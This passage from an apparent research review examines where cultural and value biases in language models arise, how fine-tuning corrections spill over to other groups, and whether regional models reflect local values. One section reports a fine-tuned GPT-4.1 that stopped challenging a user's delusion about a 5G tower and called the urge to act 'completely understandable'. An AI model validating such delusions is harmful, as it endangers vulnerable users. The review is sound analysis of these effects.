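Sharpening could explain the change in Mistral 7B, where the United States was already the most mentioned country and went from 146 mentions to 580. It doesn't explain Olmo 3, whose base model mentioned Japan less often than India or the United States. Fine-tuning must have changed the order of the countries in that model, as well as the gaps between them.

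A similar loss of variety affects survey answers when the prompt names a country. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, gave models short descriptions of people from 12 countries in the World Values Survey, including their age, religion and general outlook, and asked for each person's answers to six questions. The standard deviation of the answers from the base version of Llama 3.1 70B was 1.22 times that of the real respondents' answers. After SFT in the Tulu 3 project, which trains Llama further with public data, the ratio was 0.59. It was 0.64 after preference optimisation and 0.60 at the end of training.

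At the SFT stage, the model's spread fell by half, while accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. The base model was no better at predicting individuals, and it received a plainer prompt than the others. Still, the result suggests that SFT can make the people of a country seem more alike than they are, as well as affect which country a model assumes.

### Stances that models learn in fine-tuning

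Comparing published versions of a model can show that its behaviour changed between two stages, but the versions differ in so many ways that the cause is hard to identify. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ran the later stages of training themselves and varied the data. They used four base models, Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 (4 and 8 billion), and saved copies throughout training.

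The researchers measured values with 550 questions on 11 topics from PRISM, such as whether a country should stop immigration. Each saved copy of the model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgments and agreed with 92%.

The models were fine-tuned on one of two public datasets. WildChat consists of real conversations with ChatGPT, while Alpaca consists of tasks and answers that an older OpenAI model wrote. Training the smaller Llama on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, and this probability came close to its peak within the first 9% of the training. Training it on Alpaca barely changed the probability of a neutral answer but raised that of a supportive answer by 0.15.

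These shifts matched the data. About 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral, and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. The people who assembled the datasets wanted to teach models to follow instructions and probably gave little thought to immigration. WildChat's neutrality may come from GPT-3.5, which wrote the answers and tended to avoid taking sides. If so, the models learned to answer cautiously as much as they learned a set of values.

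Next, the researchers applied three methods of preference optimisation with two standard datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They report little or no change in values. This fits the results on abortion, where no stance moved by more than 0.13 with UltraFeedback, but it fits less well on climate change, where one method, SimPO, raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.27.

The researchers suspected that the effects were mostly small because the chosen and rejected answers in these datasets express similar values and differ mainly in style. To test this, they had a Qwen model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, and marked the supportive ones as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then raised the probability of support on immigration by 0.53 in the smaller Llama. When they marked the opposing answers as better, the model moved only part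 of the way towards opposition. Reinforcement learning with a separate scoring model had almost no effect in either direction, because its usual settings penalise large departures from the starting model.

This result is encouraging for domain correction. A clinic that collects pairs of answers should make sure the two answers in each pair differ on what it wants to change, such as whether to involve the family. The result may also explain why Guo and colleagues had more success with pairs chosen for the gap in their cultural ratings than with most of the general datasets they tried.

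Bhatia and colleagues did not study pretraining and left its role to future work. Their experiment shows that SFT can change a model's stances quickly, but not how much of the final result the base model had already determined. Later training also moves different models in different directions. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compares base and finished models on situations where a cultural norm conflicts with someone's personal preference. Later training made Llama, and to a lesser extent Qwen, more willing to allow the personal preference, while DeepSeek and Mistral became more likely to follow the norm.

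### Tracing answers back to the pretraining text

The most direct evidence that the skew appears during pretraining comes from a model whose corpus anyone can search. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) studied OLMo-7B, an early OLMo model, and its corpus, Dolma. They had the model complete sentences about food, such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat", 300 times for each of 110 cultures, and did the same for clothing.

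They then searched the corpus for the source of each item. If the model answered "miso soup" for Japan, for example, they found the documents that mention miso soup and counted those with a strong link to Japan. A document usually qualified if the soup and the country appeared close enough together to fit in the model's context window, and if it mentioned Japan at least as often as all other cultures combined. They repeated the count for every other culture for which the model had given the same answer. If Japan stood out clearly, they classed miso soup as something the model had memorised about Japan.

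The model had memorised more about cultures that appear in more documents. The rank correlation was 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. It had memorised at least one food for 97 of the 110 cultures, but at least one item of clothing for only 45.

For most cultures, the model gave mainly generic items such as chicken, rice and jeans, which made up 79% of its answers on food and 91% on clothing. Some of this is realistic, since people almost everywhere wear jeans. But the model also attributed items it had memorised for one culture to another, such as kimonos to South Koreans. The cultures these items came from tended to be those with more documents on the subject. For food, memorised items made up 42% of the answers about Mexico and none of those about Trinidad.

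This is good evidence that gaps in the corpus lead to gaps in cultural knowledge, although Li and colleagues studied only one model and two topics and did not test the effect of changing the corpus. The study offers less evidence about preference, because every prompt named a culture and the model never had to choose one. The generic answers do show that a model can give a very common item instead of a more specific one it also knows.

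The study of 24 languages also suggests that the skew appears in pretraining, although its researchers attribute the bias to SFT. They compared each language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, with the average number of countries the eight models named in that language. The rank correlation was 0.84. On average, the models named about 157 countries in English, which makes up 45% of the archive, and about 38 in Amharic, which makes up 0.003%.

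That correlation is high, but it doesn't show which stage produced the skew. All eight models had been through later training, and languages with a lot of web text probably have more fine-tuning examples too. Part of the correlation may also be arithmetic. In Amharic, 87% of the answers named either Ethiopia or no place, which left few chances for any other country to appear.

### Preferences that survive later training

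The broadest and most recent evidence that the skew appears during pretraining comes from *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tested more than 780 saved versions of open models, from the first steps of pretraining to the finished product. The study used pairs of sentences, such as one that calls Italians lazy and one that calls them diligent, and counted how often a model assigned a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence. In the OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters, most of the increase in this score came in the first 7% of pretraining, and the score then stayed fairly steady through SFT and preference optimisation. The models' stereotypes also tended to match the words that appear together in their corpora.

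In another experiment, the researchers weakened the stereotype by disrupting the part of the sentence that names the group, then restored the stereotype by copying in activations from an undisturbed run. In the finished model, activations from the base model worked about as well as the finished model's own, and the reverse was also true. Later training seems to have left the underlying association largely intact.

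This looks hard to reconcile with the large changes in country mentions after SFT, especially as both groups tested OLMo-2-7B. The results probably differ because the groups measured different things. Yahia and colleagues compared the probabilities of two prewritten sentences, which shows what the model associates with a group. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues had the model write an answer, and developers use SFT to change how a model answers. After SFT, a model can use Japan as its example far more often even if all its associations with Japan stay the same.

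Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective correction has to happen in pretraining, but their results suggest that this would be difficult. They compared models trained on 25 data mixtures and found broadly similar stereotypes in all of them. Leaving out Reddit text brought gender scores closer to neutral but moved race scores in opposite directions on two tests. One three-to-one blend of two corpora produced more stereotyping than either corpus alone. A curator who adds or drops a source can't assume that the model's preferences will shift in proportion.

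To separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, trained OLMo-7B and T5-11B each on its own fine-tuning data and on the other's. They then tested the models for 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate. Models that shared a pretrained base had more similar biases than models that shared fine-tuning data. They distinguish a latent bias, acquired in pretraining, from the observed bias in a model's answers, which fine-tuning can strengthen or weaken.

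Bhatia and colleagues used a similar design, training each of their base models on both WildChat and Alpaca, but the stances mostly followed the fine-tuning data. The results may differ because a fine-tuning example can state an opinion on immigration outright, whereas few examples are likely to demonstrate a reasoning error. Cultural preferences could follow either pattern. An answer that recommends telling only the patient about a diagnosis states a norm openly, while a story set in an American suburb conveys its assumptions without stating them.

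Values can also survive later training. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined the scoring models used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers usually build from an existing language model. Among one-word answers to the question of what is the greatest thing ever, a scoring model built on Llama scored "Freedom" highest and one built on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences. The pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma already differed in the same way across a longer list of words about achievement and relationships.

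The researchers then trained their own scoring models on identical data. The gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed during the first third of training but did not close. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs of answers, and even that was not enough to close the gap between either model and Qwen. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for politics, where a model's behaviour correlates strongly with the stances in its training data. This correlation is already present in most base models and persists through later training.

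Local corrections may have far fewer than 100,000 pairs available (Guo and colleagues had at most 1,513 for each culture), but the content of the pairs probably matters more than their number. The 100,000 figure comes from Christian and colleagues, who used general preference data that nobody had chosen to shift the balance between freedom and love. Bhatia and colleagues moved a model's stance a long way with fewer than 10,000 pairs whose two responses differed on that stance. The freedom and love result also rests mostly on one-word answers and is only loosely related to the difference between individualist and collectivist cultures.

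### Knowledge, preference and the choice of correction

Searching a corpus is the best way to explain missing knowledge. If OLMo-7B had little chance to learn what people in Trinidad eat, fine-tuning examples will help only if they contain the missing facts, and a few thousand examples can't contain many. For such places, the developer has to add text, as the makers of regional models do. Corpus searches are less useful for explaining why a model chooses one country by default, because it can have learned a great deal about two countries and still nearly always choose the same one.

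Comparing stages is more useful for preferences because it shows when a default changes, but not why. SFT teaches a model to answer requests and narrows its range of answers, and either effect could bring out an existing preference. Experiments that change the data while keeping the base model fixed give the best evidence about causes, but so far they have measured stances on contested issues, not which country's customs a model assumes. All the stage comparisons use open models with at most 72 billion parameters, since the makers of the leading commercial models generally don't publish their base versions.

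The evidence suggests that a developer who wants to reduce the preference for Japan should look first at the fine-tuning answers and the models that wrote them. The preference for the United States goes back to pretraining, but later training can evidently override such a default, at least in how the model answers questions. In Qwen2.5-7B, mentions of the United States fell from 385 to 304 after later training, and mentions of China rose from 32 to 310.

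Swapping the fine-tuning data of OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 would test whether the skew comes from the SFT examples or the base model. After SFT, the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 heavily favoured the United States, and that of Olmo 3 heavily favoured Japan. The data for both is public, so researchers could fine-tune each base model on the other's examples and ask the 1,320 questions again, preferably in several languages. If the preference for Japan appeared in whichever model was trained on Olmo 3's examples, developers could correct it without pretraining a new model.

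## Whether a correction in one place causes errors in another

Fine-tuning can shift a model's stance with fairly little data, which helps a clinic correct its chatbot cheaply, but it often changes the chatbot's other behaviour too. An adapter affects every answer while it is on, so one that a clinic trains on questions about diagnoses may also change the chatbot's advice about marriage or money. This spillover is the main objection to domain correction.

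### A correction for American personas

Czolgowski and Iyasele, at the University of Colorado Boulder, ran the most direct test of cultural spillover. They used one question from the World Values Survey, about how important God is in the respondent's life on a scale from 1 to 10. In China 52% of respondents chose 1, and in the United States 39% chose 10. They divided respondents by country, sex, age and education and kept the 63 groups with at least ten people: 23 Chinese, 23 Slovak and 17 American. They described each group to a model as a persona, such as an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, and asked for that person's answer 100 times.

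The researchers tested Google's Gemma 3 12B, the Polish model Bielik 11B and Alibaba's Qwen3 4B. They used Slovakia in place of Poland, which is missing from the survey's latest wave. They compared a model's answers with a group's using the normalised Wasserstein distance, where a lower score means a closer match. Gemma answered 7 for almost every persona. The researchers couldn't fine-tune it because the software they ran it with didn't give access to its weights.

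For each of the other two models, they trained an adapter on the five personas it matched worst, all American for Bielik and all Chinese for Qwen. To avoid teaching the models the right answers, they left out every question on religion and used the survey's questions on politics, economics, family and other subjects. They trained Bielik's adapter on 1,180 examples and Qwen's on 1,003, each consisting of a persona, a question and the group's most common answer. Training took less than 15 minutes per model.

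The table shows average distances before and after training, calculated from the published figures.

| Personas | Bielik 11B (American targets) | Qwen3 4B (Chinese targets) |
|---|---|---|
| The five targets | 0.34 → 0.28 | 0.58 → 0.66 |
| Americans who were not targets | 0.27 → 0.27 | 0.35 → 0.30 |
| Chinese who were not targets | 0.17 → 0.25 | 0.40 → 0.48 |
| Slovaks | 0.25 → 0.22 | 0.29 → 0.29 |

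Bielik improved on all five of its targets, by 16.8% on average. But its error on the 23 Chinese personas rose by an average of 50.2%, and it did worse on 20 of them. Before the training, the five personas it matched worst were all American. Afterwards, the five worst were all Chinese, and four of them were aged 65 or over.

The 50.2% figure somewhat overstates the damage because it averages each persona's percentage change, and many Chinese personas started with small errors. Even after the training, Bielik's average distance was slightly smaller for Chinese personas than for American ones. However, the correction made the model a little worse overall. Its average error over all 63 personas rose from about 0.23 to 0.25, and its largest error for any persona rose from 0.37 to 0.44.

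A developer who looked only at the average for the 58 personas outside the target group could easily have missed this. The average distance rose by 0.077 for the 23 Chinese personas, fell by 0.032 for the 23 Slovak ones and rose by 0.008 for the 12 remaining Americans:

(23 × 0.077 − 23 × 0.032 + 12 × 0.008) ÷ 58 ≈ 0.019

The Slovak gains cancelled about two-fifths of the Chinese losses. Because the changes went in opposite directions, they also varied widely between personas. A significance test compares the average change with that variation, so the test found no significant harm.

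Bielik seems to have learned to give higher numbers for everyone. This made its answers more accurate for the Slovak personas, because the average Slovak answer (6.4) is close to the American one (6.7), and less accurate for the Chinese personas, whose average is 2.8. Every training example described an American, so the model could not learn from the data to treat other people differently. Czolgowski and Iyasele report a correlation of 0.57 between a persona's cultural distance from the targets and the change in its error. But they measured cultural distance as the gap between national averages. This gap can take only three values here, so the correlation mostly repeats the comparison by country.

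### Why the same method failed on Qwen

Qwen got worse on four of its five Chinese targets, by 13.5% to 24.0%, and barely changed on the fifth. It also got worse on 16 of the 18 other Chinese personas but improved on 15 of the 17 American personas. The researchers suggest that preference training had taught Qwen to avoid answers that play down religion, and that a model with 4 billion parameters may be too small to learn the correction. They tested neither explanation. They also say that the adapter pushed answers down, towards Chinese secularism, but their charts for the worst-matched persona show the answers moving up.

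A simpler explanation is that both adapters learned to choose high numbers, perhaps because the most common answers to the other questions were often high. Meyer and colleagues found similar habits on personality questionnaires. Reversing the scale, so that 1 means "very important", would help to test this. Bielik's answers should then move towards 1 if it learned something about American religion from the adapter, but they would still move up if it only learned to choose high numbers.

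The study covers one question, three countries and one wording of the prompt. Training on the most common answer also discards the disagreement within each group. Among American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, 37% chose 10, so a model that always answered 10 would be wrong about most of them. Preference optimisation might cause less spillover than the supervised fine-tuning used here. It worked better than supervised fine-tuning in Guo and colleagues' CARE experiments, but the Colorado researchers left that comparison to future work. Their results show that a correction can do serious damage elsewhere, but not how often it does.

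### Corrections for stereotypes

Attempts to reduce social bias provide more evidence. Stereotypes and cultural common sense both involve guessing something about a person from a social cue. It is reasonable to infer that a Japanese employee who bows deeply is greeting a superior, but not that a colleague who struggles with computers must be old. A correction that discourages stereotyping might also discourage reasonable cultural inferences.

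Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Mitigation or Cultural Commonsense?*, tested this with SOBACO, a set of paired questions in Japanese. One pair describes a couple, Sato and Suzuki, and asks which is female. In one version, Suzuki has hit Sato, and the right answer is that nobody can tell. In the other, Sato celebrated the Shichi-go-san festival at ages three and seven, and the right answer is Sato, because boys celebrate it at five.

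The researchers tried four prompts meant to reduce bias on ten models, including Llama 3, GPT-4o mini and the Japanese Swallow models. They also fine-tuned the largest Swallow model on questions from BBQ, the test of stereotyped guesses. When bias fell, accuracy on the cultural questions usually fell too, by as much as 75%. Across the models and prompts, the two changes had a rank correlation of 0.61. Accuracy on a test of general common sense mostly held steady under the prompts, and changes in it had a correlation of only 0.03 with changes in bias.

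The corrections may have made the models answer "unknown" more often rather than erased their knowledge of Japan. "Unknown" is always the right answer to SOBACO's bias questions and rarely the right answer to its cultural ones, and the general test doesn't offer it as an option, so this change alone would produce all these results. The 75% fall also supports this explanation. No model started above 67%, so this one must have ended at about 17% or lower, roughly half of what random guessing would achieve. The model probably still knew about the festival but no longer used that knowledge to draw a conclusion. In that case, a better instruction about when to draw conclusions might help more than extra text about Japan. The researchers didn't try a prompt that mentions both stereotypes and culture.

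Correcting one kind of bias can also worsen another. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, used direct preference optimisation to reduce gender bias in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then tested nine kinds of bias. Overall results improved for most kinds but, as in the persona study, the overall figures didn't show the harm. On questions that didn't give enough information for an answer, all three models became significantly worse about physical appearance, and scores also fell on sexual orientation and disability.

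In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) ran 160 corrections on ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. A combined score for fairness and coherence improved significantly for the targeted bias in 20.6% of cases and got significantly worse in 31.5% of the checks on other biases. The methods often failed on their own targets too, so some of the damage may come from crude methods rather than a close link between the biases. Leaving a model's weights alone does not guarantee that other biases stay unaffected, since two of the methods change the model's activations while it runs, much like the steering that some supporters of a single adaptable model favour.

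### Harmless answers that shift other views

A cultural correction might consist of sensible advice about budgets, manners or work, and is unlikely to contain anything offensive. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) tested whether inoffensive material can change a model's views on other subjects. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on dry, defensible, right-leaning answers to 200 economics questions, and trained another copy on left-leaning answers to the same questions. Each model then shifted in the direction of its training answers on most other subjects, including criminal justice and the environment. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift was 0.19 to the right and 0.17 to the left.

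Datasets that a company might use had similar effects. Training on 62 questions about business and finance produced about three-quarters of the shift. Training on 50 workplace-policy answers that stressed structural causes and the affected employee's point of view moved the model left by 0.15.

The researchers trained one version of the model on 100 answers that favoured country music and never mentioned politics. When they then asked it 85 leading questions designed to draw out hard-right views, its score for extreme content rose from 0.09 to 0.65. Cultural correction could have similar side effects, because a taste for certain music, food or family customs may go together with political opinions in the training text. For example, a clinic in Lima that trains its chatbot to involve relatives in medical decisions could also make it more traditional about women's careers.

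The size of the effect varies a lot. The economics answers moved the open model Gemma 3 12B by only 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. On an existing set of opinion polls, GPT-4.1's partisan score changed by at most 0.04. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* also reports that ideological shifts shrink as questions move further from the training topic, although they still affected a task that measured gender bias.

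Graham and colleagues cite *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley et al., 2025), in which training a model on an outdated classification of birds gave it an unexpected new identity. None of these experiments involved correcting a cultural preference, so they show that this kind of spillover is possible but not how large it would be in such a correction.

### Weaker safety behaviour and lost skills

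Fine-tuning can also undo some of a model's safety training. Graham and colleagues cite three earlier studies that found weaker safety behaviour after fine-tuning on almost any dataset, and their own results suggest that a change of tone may be enough. They trained GPT-4.1 on 100 accurate answers about food safety, written in the style of a wellness magazine. Its score for challenging users' dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.58. When a user blamed a 5G tower for intrusive thoughts, the original model firmly corrected the mistake, while the fine-tuned model told the user that wanting to take decisive action was "completely understandable". A clinic that wants a warmer chatbot should therefore test whether it still contradicts patients when necessary.

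The researchers distinguish between a model that picks up an ideology and one that loses its safety training, but some of their results look like a mixture of both. The model trained on right-leaning economics also became more extreme on leading questions from the far left, which a purely right-wing shift wouldn't cause. Its score on those questions rose from 0.11 to 0.31, slightly more than its rise from 0.09 to 0.28 on the far-right ones.

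Further training can also weaken a model's skills, as when Tiny Aya became worse at mathematics after Sahu and colleagues trained it on cultural examples. GPT-4.1 generally lost less skill in the ideology experiments. Its accuracy on school mathematics stayed within one point of the original, except after training on false claims about food, when it fell by 16 points. A company that checks only for lost skills could therefore miss a large shift in views.

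Fine-tuning a model on an unrelated task can also make it forget cultural knowledge. In *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on two ordinary English exercises, one of which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing. They updated only about a tenth of the weights each time. The model's scores on cultural tests fell when they updated the parts most involved in answering cultural questions, but hardly changed when they updated parts with no such role. The model got better at the exercises in both cases. A law firm could therefore damage its model's cultural knowledge by training it on contracts, but might avoid this by choosing which weights to update.

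When a developer corrects the same model repeatedly, later corrections may spread further beyond their intended domain than the first. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) examines whether behaviour that a model learns under one opening instruction stays confined to that instruction. Earlier fine-tuning without any such instruction made later training spread more widely, even when the two rounds taught different behaviours.

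### Neurons that matter for particular cultures

Some supporters of domain correction hope that more precise edits will avoid the problem. Yamamoto and colleagues studied individual neurons, the single values that a model computes inside each layer, to find which parts of a model matter for cultural questions. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to right answers about everyday life in 16 countries, then excluded those that only helped with the question format or responded to country names.

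The remaining neurons made up less than 1% of the total. Switching them off lowered Gemma 3 12B's accuracy on cultural questions from 64% to 38%, while its scores on two general language tests changed by less than three points. The effect was less limited to cultural questions in Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the six models, whose accuracy on general common-sense questions fell from 77% to 52%.

The researchers also looked for neurons tied to a single country. Switching off the Mexican ones harmed answers about Mexico most and, on average, answers about Spain second most. An edit for one country could therefore affect others with a shared history. This pattern was much less clear on NormAd, the test of social norms, so the neurons seem to be tied more closely to facts than to etiquette and values. No single neuron controlled the answers about a whole culture, and even the most important one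 for Iran helped with only 38% of the Iranian questions they examined.

*Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) also reports separate neurons for particular cultures but finds them mostly in the upper layers, not the lower and middle ones. Yamamoto and colleagues couldn't reproduce this result with Gemma. In *Entangled in Representations* (2025), Yu, Jeong and colleagues had three small models list the cultural items linked to their internal activations as they answered questions. The items overlapped between cultures. For example, a question about popular holiday spots in Greece also brought up Istanbul.

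Switching neurons off shows where some of a model's cultural knowledge is stored, but not that a developer could change which culture the model defaults to. Yamamoto and colleagues left cultural edits to future work.

### Keeping a correction within its target

Developers can also try to contain a correction during training, most easily by mixing in general examples to reinforce the model's usual behaviour. Graham and colleagues retrained their economics models with one ordinary assistant example for every economics example. This helped, but not reliably. The left-leaning model kept about half of its shift on other subjects, and the shift remained significant in all ten categories. The right-leaning model kept a significant shift in only two.

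The choice of general data also matters for a cultural correction, because ordinary assistant data could bring back the default that the developer wants to remove. Examples from other cultures might work better, since they would show the model where the correction doesn't apply.

Another option is to penalise change outside the target. Training would then try to reduce a combined quantity:

total loss = error on the target + λ × harm outside the target

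A larger λ protects other users better but weakens the correction. Czolgowski and Iyasele propose a penalty of this kind, based on personas outside the target group, but haven't tested it. Their results show that how the penalty measures harm would matter. With λ at 1 and harm measured as the average change over all 58 other personas, the total for Bielik's adapter would be −0.058 + 0.019, which is below zero, so the adapter would count as a success. With harm measured on the Chinese personas alone, the total would be −0.058 + 0.077, which is above zero, and training would move away from that adapter. A penalty should therefore measure each group separately, so that gains for one group don't offset losses for another.

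Existing penalties have had mixed results. BiasEdit, one of the methods Chand and colleagues tested, makes a small change to the weights, with a penalty meant to preserve ordinary language ability. It reduced the targeted stereotype in 72.5% of runs, more often than any other method, but its results also varied the most. In one run that reduced another bias, the model's coherence fell by more than 20%. The penalty wasn't designed to prevent new stereotypes about other groups. Direct preference optimisation also discourages large departures from the original model, but Paraschou and colleagues still found spillover with it.

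A developer can avoid spillover into other domains by turning the adapter off there, which restores the model's original behaviour. If Bielik's adapter had been on only for American personas, the Chinese ones would have been unaffected. But this can't prevent errors within the domain where the adapter is on. Of the 12 Americans outside the target group, six improved and six got worse. The clinic in Lima would have the same problem with patients who don't want their families involved. The system also has to recognise when the correction applies, and a wrong guess would give someone the wrong culture's answers.

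Czolgowski and Iyasele describe OpinionGPT, which lets users choose among eleven adapters that each represent a different group's views. This makes the choice visible, but having to choose would be tedious for someone who just wants help with a letter.

Before training anything, a developer could put a few examples in the prompt. Graham and colleagues gave the original GPT-4.1 five of their economics answers this way. The examples produced most of the intended shift on economics questions and changed answers on other subjects much less than fine-tuning did. They also showed the direction in which fine-tuning would push the model, although fine-tuning sometimes caused large shifts that the examples did not.

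### The upkeep of many corrections

A single clinic has one correction to maintain, but a company covering 20 domains in 50 cultures would have 1,000 combinations to retest whenever it moved to a new base model.

The computing time would be modest. In the Colorado study, training Bielik's adapter took about 14 minutes on one graphics processor, and questioning a model about all 63 personas took about 16. At half an hour each, 1,000 corrections would take 500 hours, or about three weeks on one processor. But this estimate covers only one-digit answers to a single question.

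Human raters would cost far more. If one person spent a minute on each of 200 answers per combination, the company would need about 3,300 hours of rating. At $18 an hour, which some of Guo and colleagues' raters earned, that would cost about $60,000, or $180,000 with three raters per answer. Doctors and lawyers would charge much more, and the company might struggle to find enough of them in 50 countries.

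Testing for spillover would add more work. If each of the 1,000 corrections could affect any of the other 999 combinations, the company would have almost a million pairs to check. In practice, it would test a sample and concentrate on groups whose answers differ most from the target's. Adapters that are on only in their own domain would greatly reduce the number of checks, which is one of the best arguments for them.

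Developers who curate the training data still have 1,000 combinations to test if they claim that one general model works in 20 domains and 50 cultures, but they don't have to train and store 1,000 corrections. The clinic has much less to do, because it needs to check only its own use. Upkeep is therefore a stronger argument against one company trying to correct everything than against local organisations correcting their own systems.

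### Spillover from a new data mix

Supporters of data curation can argue that Bielik's problem came from training on one group alone. If the data had also included Chinese and Slovak answers, the model could have learned to associate high numbers with some groups and low numbers with others. Xu and colleagues' joint adapter for 18 countries offers some support for this argument, although it didn't improve the match for every country.

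Researchers could easily extend the Colorado experiment by training Bielik once on the five American targets and once on all 63 personas, with the same number of examples each time. If the second version improved on the American personas without getting worse on the Chinese ones, broader data would have a clear advantage. This would still be a test of fine-tuning. Nobody has run an equivalent experiment on the full data mix of a large general model, and it would cost far more.

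Evidence from pretraining is less reassuring. Yahia and colleagues found that changing the mix of sources affected stereotypes unpredictably. Adding Indonesian text might likewise change a model's answers about Malaysia, or about religion in general.

A balanced mix of training data isn't necessarily neutral either. Graham and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on economics answers that they had written to be balanced, and the model still moved to the right on subjects that the training data never mentioned. The original model probably leaned left, so the shift may have been an improvement.

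Changes like this are harder to notice in a general model. With an adapter for American users, a worse answer for a Chinese user is plainly a side effect. A developer who rebalances the data for everyone has no untouched group to compare against, and may discover that answers for elderly Chinese users got worse only by testing for it. The change would also reach every company that builds on the model. A clinic can switch off a faulty adapter the day it finds the fault, but a fault in the general data may stay in the model until the developer retrains it.

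## Whether more local data produces local values

Supporters of curation expect that adding Indonesian text to a model's training data will bring the model closer to Indonesians' values. Governments and companies that build models for one country or region often make the same assumption. Their models are natural experiments, because they were usually trained on more local text than a general model of the same size.

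Developers train some of these models from scratch, which lets them choose all the text. They make others by further pretraining an existing model on more text, much of it in local languages. The cheapest option is to fine-tune a foreign model on requests and answers in local languages. If local text carries local values, the models trained from scratch should show those values most clearly.

### Indian models and American opinions

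*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compares six models built for India with six general ones. It describes four of the Indian models as fine-tuned versions of foreign models: Sarvam-M (from Mistral 3.1), Airavata and Gajendra (from Llama 2) and Aryabhatta (from Gemma). A fifth, Nanda, builds on Llama 3. An Indian company seems to have pretrained the sixth, Krutrim-2, from scratch.

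The researchers first placed the models on the Inglehart–Welzel map by asking each of its ten questions 100 times. When they asked in English and named no country, every Indian model was further from India than the United States is. Asking in Hindi brought the Indian models about 18% closer to India, while telling them to answer as an average Indian brought them only 6% closer. Sarvam-M came closest of the Indian models, but the Mistral model it was made from was closer.

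They then used 94 opinion questions on which Indians and Americans differ, and scored each model as follows:

lean = (similarity to India − similarity to the US) ÷ (1 − similarity between India and the US)

On a scale from −1 (exactly matching American answers) to +1 (exactly matching Indian answers), no model leaned significantly towards India. Sarvam-M scored about −0.22, and Nanda and Krutrim-2 also leaned towards the United States, even though Krutrim-2 was trained from scratch. The other three Indian models were close to neutral.

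These models may resemble Americans less than their scores suggest. When asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country, 17% of Indians and 63% of Americans answered "very bad", while Sarvam-M gave that answer a probability of 98% and Llama 3.1 8B gave it 99%. The models may have learned to reject military rule in later training, which would bring their answers closer to Americans' on this question without making them representative of Americans.

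Comparing the Indian models with their originals gives better evidence about the effect of the extra training. On 46 questions about Indian customs, accuracy fell from 57% to 45% for Gajendra, from 57% to 52% for Airavata and from 81% to 79% for Sarvam-M. It rose only for Aryabhatta, from 50% to 53%. On Indian etiquette questions from NormAd, Sarvam-M scored 35%, close to random guessing, while the original Mistral model scored 61%. The drop amounts to only seven or eight of the 29 questions, but Sarvam-M did slightly better than Mistral on American etiquette, and a general loss of ability would probably have lowered both scores.

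Agarwal and colleagues also asked 115 Indians to write short essays about a favourite food, festival and public figure, and an email asking for leave. Some wrote alone, and others received suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M as they typed. For foods and public figures, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian. When one participant chose India's Independence Day as a festival, Sarvam-M proposed a barbecue. It did usually suggest Diwali as a festival, whereas GPT-4o suggested Christmas.

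When researchers told Sarvam-M that the user was Indian, all its first suggestions became Indian, but the descriptions were still generic or exotic, such as "vibrant and joyful" and "spices that tell a story". Essays written with GPT-4o averaged 0.559 on a measure of similarity to essays that people wrote alone, compared with 0.575 for Sarvam-M and 0.578 for the prompted Sarvam-M. The Indian model had a small advantage, but a general model with a one-sentence prompt might have done as well, and the study didn't test this.

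### Language ability and survey answers

A model may also get better at a language without coming closer to its speakers' values. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested this with three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and three OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o. They prompted the models in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese to imagine surveying a group of people on a topic and to write down the replies. The prompts named no country, so the language was the only clue to which population was meant. They calculated the share of replies in favour of each topic and correlated these shares with those in the World Values Survey and its European counterpart.

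For Gemma, higher scores on language tests went with a closer match to local opinion in all four languages. For the OpenAI models, the relationship was positive in English (regression coefficient 0.11), not significant in Danish or Portuguese, and negative in Dutch (−0.19). Each family contributed only three models, so one unusual model could change these results. The best correlations with real opinion were only about 0.4.

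A model's consistency across questions on the same topic predicted its match with local opinion better than its language ability did. All the models were less consistent than repeated samples of real respondents. Some of Gemma's apparent progress could therefore come from more consistent answers, although Rystrøm and colleagues tried to adjust for this.

In Dutch, five of the six models gave answers closer to American opinion than to opinion in the countries where people speak the language. Three did so in Danish and none in Portuguese. Dutch has more text online than Danish, so the amount of text can't explain the difference between those two languages.

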